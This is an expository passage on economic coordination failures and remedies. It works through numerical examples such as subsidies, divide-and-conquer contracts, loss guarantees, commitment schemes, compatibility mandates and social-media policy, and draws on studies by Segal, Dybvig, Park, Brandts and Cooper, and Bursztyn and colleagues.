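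Liebowitz and Margolis later proposed a stricter test, under which an outcome is inefficient in an economically interesting sense only if people could have improved on it with what they knew at the time. David replied that his main point was that small early events can determine which standard survives, whether or not that standard is inferior. The history of QWERTY supports his point about early events, but present evidence does not show that typists have lost anything by keeping the layout.

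## Choosing a remedy and working out its cost

After estimating a loss, an analyst still has to work out why it persists. If a good equilibrium exists but players have not reached it, they need a reason to expect one another to move. If no equilibrium is good, only a change in payoffs will help, because players would drift back after any announcement. The ten households with no telephones have the first problem, and the six scholars have the second.

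### Paying people to take part

Scholar 1 loses 0.9 by attending the conference even when everyone else is there. If the organiser pays her 0.91 to attend, full attendance becomes an equilibrium, because scholar 2 gains 0.1 by attending once scholar 1 comes. But attendance by only scholars 3 to 6 is still an equilibrium, because scholar 2 would lose 0.4 by joining them and scholar 1 would lose 0.49 even after her payment.

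The organiser can remove that equilibrium by also paying 0.41 to scholar 2 for attending. Scholars 3 to 6 attend whatever the other two do, so scholar 2 now gains 0.01 by coming even if scholar 1 stays at home. Scholar 1 can predict this, and she then gains 0.01 by coming too. The payments total 1.32, while welfare rises by 3.2. Because the payments only transfer money, the true cost is the trouble of raising it. The organiser could collect it from scholars 3 to 6, who each gain 1 when the other two come. A levy of 0.33 on each of them, due only if all six attend, would cover the payments without giving anyone a reason to stay at home.

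These sums assume that the organiser knows everyone's payoffs. An organiser who cannot tell the scholars apart would have to offer all six 0.91, or 5.46 in total. The gap between flat and targeted subsidies is wider for the telephone-style service at a price of 0.16. Cutting the price to zero connects everybody and costs 0.16 per head, while paying each reluctant person just enough to stay in the full network would cost only 0.013 per head. Both raise welfare by 0.084, so the flat subsidy does more harm than good if raising each unit of money wastes more than about half a unit elsewhere.

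### Unequal payments to identical people

The cheapest way to get the ten identical households to connect is to pay them different amounts. The first to connect would lose 9, so the planner pays it slightly more than 9. The second can count on the first and needs 7, and the next three need 5, 3 and 1. The sixth gains 1 without any payment, so it connects anyway, and so do the rest. The payments total about 25, for a welfare gain of 90. Equal payments would have to be 9 each, because with anything less an empty network would remain an equilibrium, and they would cost 90, as much as the whole welfare gain.

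*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies sellers who can count on their customers to coordinate as the seller would like. A seller of telephone lines in that position could charge each household almost 9 on top of the cost of the line and earn almost 90 in total. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) considers the case where the seller cannot count on this. The seller then uses an approach economists call "divide and conquer", paying the first five households and charging the last five almost 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which only just covers the payments.

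Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, found the same need for inequality among workers. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 20% if neither of two workers makes an effort, 40% if one does and 90% if both do. Effort costs a worker 1, and the employer pays bonuses only if the project succeeds. A worker who expects no help needs a bonus of 1/0.2 = 5, but one who expects the other to try needs only 1/0.5 = 2. If both are offered 2, neither trying is an equilibrium. Offering one worker 5 and the other 2 removes that equilibrium at an expected cost of 6.3, while offering both 5 would cost 9. Winter showed that the best scheme pays every worker a different amount exactly when each additional worker's effort adds more than the last. Tiny differences between workers can then lead to large differences in pay, which staff may well resent.

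The cost also depends on whom the planner starts with. Suppose two people each pay 3 for a line, and contact is worth 6 to one and 2 to the other. If the planner starts with the person who values contact less, that person needs 3, and the planner can then charge the other person 3. If the planner starts with the person who values contact more, that person also needs 3, but the second person then needs another 1. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves a general version of this result for games with a potential function, including those in which players need different weights. In a network, the planner should start with people who value contact little relative to how much others value contact with them. The number of links a person has does not affect the order, although favouring the best-connected people is often recommended.

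Chan also proves that divide and conquer is optimal even if the planner does not expect the worst outcome, as long as the prediction is at least as pessimistic for the planner as the outcome with the highest potential. A more optimistic planner may be able to pay less. In the earlier example, ten players each receive 12 from the joint option if at least seven choose it. If the safe option pays 5, the planner can pay the first six players 5 each and charge the last four 7 each, at a net cost of 2. If the players instead follow the average rule, they value the joint option at 4.8, and a flat subsidy of 0.2 each, also 2 in total, is enough to make them choose it.

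The scheme depends on players knowing what others have been offered. The sixth household connects without being paid only because it knows that five others have a reason to connect. According to *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017), divide and conquer can work when offers are public, but not when offers are private and a player who receives a surprising offer does not change her view of what the others received.

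A seller can also use the method to move everyone to the wrong choice. In one of Segal's applications, an established firm pays buyers to sign contracts that bar them from buying from a rival. Suppose three buyers would each save 3 if the rival entered, but it will enter only if all three are free to buy from it. Without entry, the established firm earns 2 from each buyer, so it can pay one buyer slightly more than 3 to sign and still make a profit of almost 3. The other two buyers each lose 3 without compensation. Keeping the rival out is inefficient because, before counting the payment, it costs the buyers 9 in total and earns the firm only 6.

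### Guarantees that cost nothing if they work

A telephone company could promise that if fewer than six households connect, it will cover the loss of each one that did and pay it a little extra. No household can then lose by connecting, so all ten connect and the company pays nothing. Dybvig and Spatt (1983) proposed such guarantees in *Adoption externalities as public goods*. In his Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria*, Dybvig (2023) compares them with deposit insurance, which stops bank runs by removing the reason to run. He contrasts them with Rohlfs's suggested discount for early adopters, which costs money even when it succeeds.

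A guarantee alone cannot bring all six scholars to the conference, because scholar 1 loses by attending even when everyone else attends. But it cuts the cost of the earlier scheme from 1.32 to 0.91. The organiser still pays 0.91 to scholar 1, but promises scholar 2 0.41 only if scholar 1 does not come. Scholar 2 attends because of the promise, and scholar 1 then attends too, so the organiser never has to pay scholar 2.

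A promise to cover losses works only if people believe it, and Dybvig points out that an insurance fund may itself lack credibility if depositors doubt its finances or the government behind it. Partial cover can also be poor value. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed, many uninsured depositors ran, and regulators then covered most of them anyway, so the regulators bore the cost of full insurance without getting all of its benefit. A promise can also be too generous. If each contact were worth only 0.5 to a household instead of 2, each household would lose 4.5 even in the full network. A promise to make up any loss, however many households connected, would still lead them all to connect, at a total cost of 45.

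The planner also needs to know how many people will join if all goes well. *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities* (Park 2003) studies the case in which each person's preferences are private and the planner knows only how likely each type of person is. The number who join then depends partly on chance, so the planner will sometimes have to pay out on a guarantee. If each of the ten households independently has an 80% chance of finding a telephone useful, and all that do connect, the expected payout is about 0.2. If the chance is 50%, the expected payout is about 6.

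Park proposes charging everyone who joins a fixed fee and dividing a fixed prize among them, either equally or by lottery. The fewer people join, the more each can expect from the prize. For the original ten households, a fee of 2.2 and a prize of 22 would be enough. If three connect, each loses 5 on the telephone but gets 22/3 − 2.2 ≈ 5.1 from the scheme. If all ten connect, their fees exactly pay for the prize. Park proves that, when preferences are private, some scheme of this form makes the best of the original equilibria the only one, at no cost on average. Going beyond that equilibrium to the optimum costs money. A private company would choose a network smaller than the best equilibrium, because that earns it the most.

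| Way to connect all ten households | Planner's net cost if all ten connect | Highest possible net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 90 | 90 |
| Payments to five households | 25 | 25 |
| Guarantee if fewer than six connect | 0 | 15 |
| Fee of 2.2 and prize of 22 | 0 | 19.8 |

The last column shows how much the planner risks paying if households do not respond as the theory predicts. The guarantee costs the most if exactly three households connect, and the prize costs the most if only one does.

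### Holding players at the optimum

Sometimes the players are already at the optimum, or a planner can place them there, and the only problem is that some want to leave. Anshelevich and Sekar show that preventing this is either cheap or not very important. They call an outcome an α-approximate equilibrium if no player can multiply her payoff by more than α by switching alone. Such an outcome may last if switching takes effort.

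Their algorithm starts by putting every player on the strategy with the highest total standalone value. Each player may then switch once to her best alternative if this multiplies her payoff by at least some factor. The algorithm runs once with a factor of α and once with 1/(α − 1), then keeps the better outcome. For any α between 1.618 and 2, this outcome is an α-approximate equilibrium. If each pair of players splits its benefit equally, the outcome has at least half of the optimal welfare at α = 2 and at least 35% at α = 1.618.

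Let A be the sum of what each player would get from her favourite strategy if she were the only one choosing it. Anshelevich and Sekar prove that payments totalling at most A are enough to stop anyone from leaving the optimum, and that the algorithm's outcome has welfare of at least (α − 1)A. If that outcome has a share ρ of the optimal welfare, then A is at most ρ/(α − 1) of the optimal welfare, and so are the payments. With α = 1.618 and ρ = 1/10, the payments are at most about 16% of the optimal welfare.

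The actual cost can be far lower. In the earlier example with four players and one-sided benefits, three players left the optimum to gain 0.01 each, and welfare fell from 4.03 to 1.07. Paying each of them slightly more than 0.01 to stay would prevent the whole loss for about 0.03. But these payments make the optimum an equilibrium without removing the other equilibria. If players 1 and 2 are already on strategy 2, they will stay there.

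Anshelevich and Sekar show that a planner who cannot compute the optimum can still use the same budget to stabilise an outcome at least as good as the one their fast approximation algorithm finds.

### Announcements, commitments and recommendations

An announcement costs almost nothing, and the planner needs to know only which equilibrium is best. But it works only if people hear it and expect others to act on it. If a household thinks that each of the other nine will connect with probability p, it expects 18p − 9 from connecting, so it connects if p is above 1/2. The scholars would ignore an announcement that all six should attend, because scholar 1 would lose by following it. An announcement can also do harm if it endorses the wrong equilibrium. In the example where ten players each get 5.5 if all choose A and 1 if all choose B, a government might endorse B by mistake. If everyone followed,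 nobody would gain by switching to A alone.

Russell Cooper and colleagues tested messages between players in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). In their stag hunt, pairs almost never reached the better equilibrium without messages. They reached it about half the time when one player could send a message, and about nine times in ten when both could. When only one player sends a message, the receiver hears what the sender plans, but the sender does not know whether the receiver believes it.

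A joint commitment gives more assurance than talk. Households could sign a contract that takes effect only if at least six of them sign. Nobody can lose by signing, because a household connected with at least five others gains at least 1. Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, since one signature changes nothing, but a bonus of 0.01 for each signer removes that equilibrium. The bonuses cost 0.1 in total, compared with 25 for paying five households directly. The planner has to enforce the contract and set the threshold correctly, because with a threshold of four the signers could lose 3 each.

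Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, simulated ways to enforce commitments on a limited budget. Rewarding firms that kept an agreement produced more coordination than punishing those that broke it, especially when the budget was small. In one version of the game, spending most of the budget on rewards for joining the agreement, rather than for keeping it, reduced coordination almost to zero. But the firms in their model gained by choosing different technologies, and players who want to match have less reason to break an agreement that others are keeping.

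A mediator can also recommend a strategy to each player. The outcome is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the recommendation when the others follow theirs. In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) prove that, except in special cases, such recommendations can improve on any equilibrium in which three or more players randomise. The six people who chose at random between two strategies with f(k) = k had an expected payoff of 3.5 each. If a mediator tosses one coin and recommends the same strategy to all six, each gets 6. The mediator needs to know very little about the players here, but they must all trust the same mediator.

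Rudov and colleagues' result does not cover the empty telephone network, where nobody randomises. Recommendations cannot help the scholars, because scholar 1 would disobey any recommendation to attend. But recommendations can make an outcome fairer. If a public coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben both use Alpha or both use Beta, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, instead of one getting 3 and the other 2.

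### Growing a group and paying temporary bonuses

Small groups coordinate more easily than large ones, so a planner can start with a few people and add others gradually. Roberto Weber tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), using a minimum-effort game like that of van Huyck and colleagues. Groups that started with 12 members fell to low effort. Weber started other groups with two members and slowly added people who had seen the earlier choices, and some of these groups still chose high effort when they reached 12.

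Adding people to a group one at a time helps because the existing members are unsure only about what the newcomer will do. With van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, 11 people who have already shown that they choose high effort need to be only slightly more than 50% sure that the twelfth will too. Without that history, each of the 12 would need to be about 94% sure of each of the others. Adding several people at once brings back some of the uncertainty, and in this game one cautious newcomer can lower everyone's payoff.

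Growing from a small group also works only if that group is worth joining. In the minimum-effort game, two people can do as well as 12, but two connected households would lose 7 each. The telephone company would have to start with six households or subsidise a smaller group until it reached that size.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied groups that were already in trouble in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006). Four "employees" each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours, and each received

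200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the group),

where B was a bonus rate. With B at 6, groups typically settled at low effort. The experimenters then raised B to 8, 10 or 14. Effort improved, but the largest increase worked no better than the smallest. This is surprising, because an employee should add hours at B = 8 only if the chance that all three others do so is above 5/8, and at B = 14 only if it is above 5/14. If everyone works 40 hours, each employee's bonus is 320 at the lower rate and 560 at the higher one, so the extra 240 bought nothing.

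When Brandts and Cooper later reduced the bonus, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. A temporary payment can therefore be enough to change expectations, though van Huyck and colleagues' groups returned to low effort in a similar test. In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper found that messages from a manager worked better than larger bonuses. The most effective messages asked for high effort, explained how everyone would benefit and suggested that the pay was good. These results apply to groups that have a good equilibrium available. Scholar 1's group does not, so a temporary bonus would bring her to the conference only while it lasted.

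### Making rival services compatible

Compatibility lets people benefit from one another without making the same choice. When Ann and Ben each had a standalone value of 3 for their favourite service, their highest total was 7, from sharing one service, but they would not keep sharing it. If the services could exchange messages, Ann and Ben would each keep their favourite and get 5, for a total of 10. If an imperfect connection delivers a share q of the full benefit of contact, the total is 6 + 4q, which is more than the 7 from sharing one service if q is above 1/4.

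A planner who wants to require compatibility doesn't have to choose the winning service, but needs to know what the connection will cost and how well it will work. The owner of the larger service may resist, because its users gain less than its rival's users and the service loses its main advantage. Suppose six people use one service and two use another, with f(k) = k. Connecting the services raises each user's payoff to 8, a gain of 2 for each user of the larger service and 6 for each user of the smaller one. Bursztyn and colleagues report that X has limited its connections with LinkedIn and Instagram, and that Meta did the same to the video service Vine.

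The ACCESS Act, a bill that would require American communication services to work with one another, was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and earlier versions had failed. A legal requirement also has to specify how services connect. If the specification is poor, everybody will be moved to an inferior standard that they can leave only by changing the law. Some choices, such as which side of the road to drive on, cannot be made compatible at all.

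### Proposals for social media

When a product harms people who do not use it, the planner may want to reduce its use, but small reductions can make things worse. Suppose ten students can use a platform. Each user gains 1 for every other user but loses 11 in wasted time, and a student who stays off it loses 3 for every user. If all ten use it, each gets 9 − 11 = −2. A student who left alone would get −27, so nobody leaves. If nobody used it, each would get 0, and a student who joined alone would get −11.

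A tax below 25 changes nobody's behaviour here. A tax above 25 makes everyone leave the platform, and the government could then abolish the tax without bringing anyone back. But a rule that removed only half of the students would lower the students' total payoff from −20 to −110, because the remaining users would have fewer contacts and those removed would feel left out. Real users differ, and many are glad the platform exists. In their 2026 policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues accept that a tax would tend to help non-users and hurt those who keep using the platform, with unclear effects on those who leave. They still think some tax could raise welfare among students like those in their experiment.

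They also list practical objections. Platforms might hide the tax from users or pay it for them. A tax on heavy use alone would be harder to administer and easier to avoid than a tax on any use. A bill from Representative Jake Auchincloss would tax social media companies to fund education and wellness programmes, but it does not specifically target the harm to non-users.

Bursztyn and colleagues see a stronger case for regulating features that make it unpleasant to stay off a platform. For example, people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. Regulators could restrict such features or change the default number and type of notifications. They would have to distinguish features that exclude people from features that improve the service, and Bursztyn and colleagues admit that adjusting algorithms is difficult. In the example with ten students, a rule would have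 to cut the loss per user from 3 to below 0.22 before anyone left.

Groups could also agree to limit their own use, for example during certain hours. Some of the brief's authors founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to organise shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in this remedy. They say it is still unclear whether many people will take part. The ten students would all benefit from a complete break, but would be worse off if only half of them took one.

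Age limits change what a whole group does at once, which no single family can do. Australia has banned accounts for children under 16. In the United States, the Kids Off Social Media Act would bar children under 13 from social media and those under 17 from personalised recommendations, but Congress had not passed it by June 2026. By early 2026, 34 states and the District of Columbia restricted phones in schools. Bursztyn and colleagues see their findings as another reason for such policies, but doubt that broad restrictions on adults would be wise, since many adults benefit from the platforms. Their experiment studied college students, so it gives no direct evidence about the children these laws affect.
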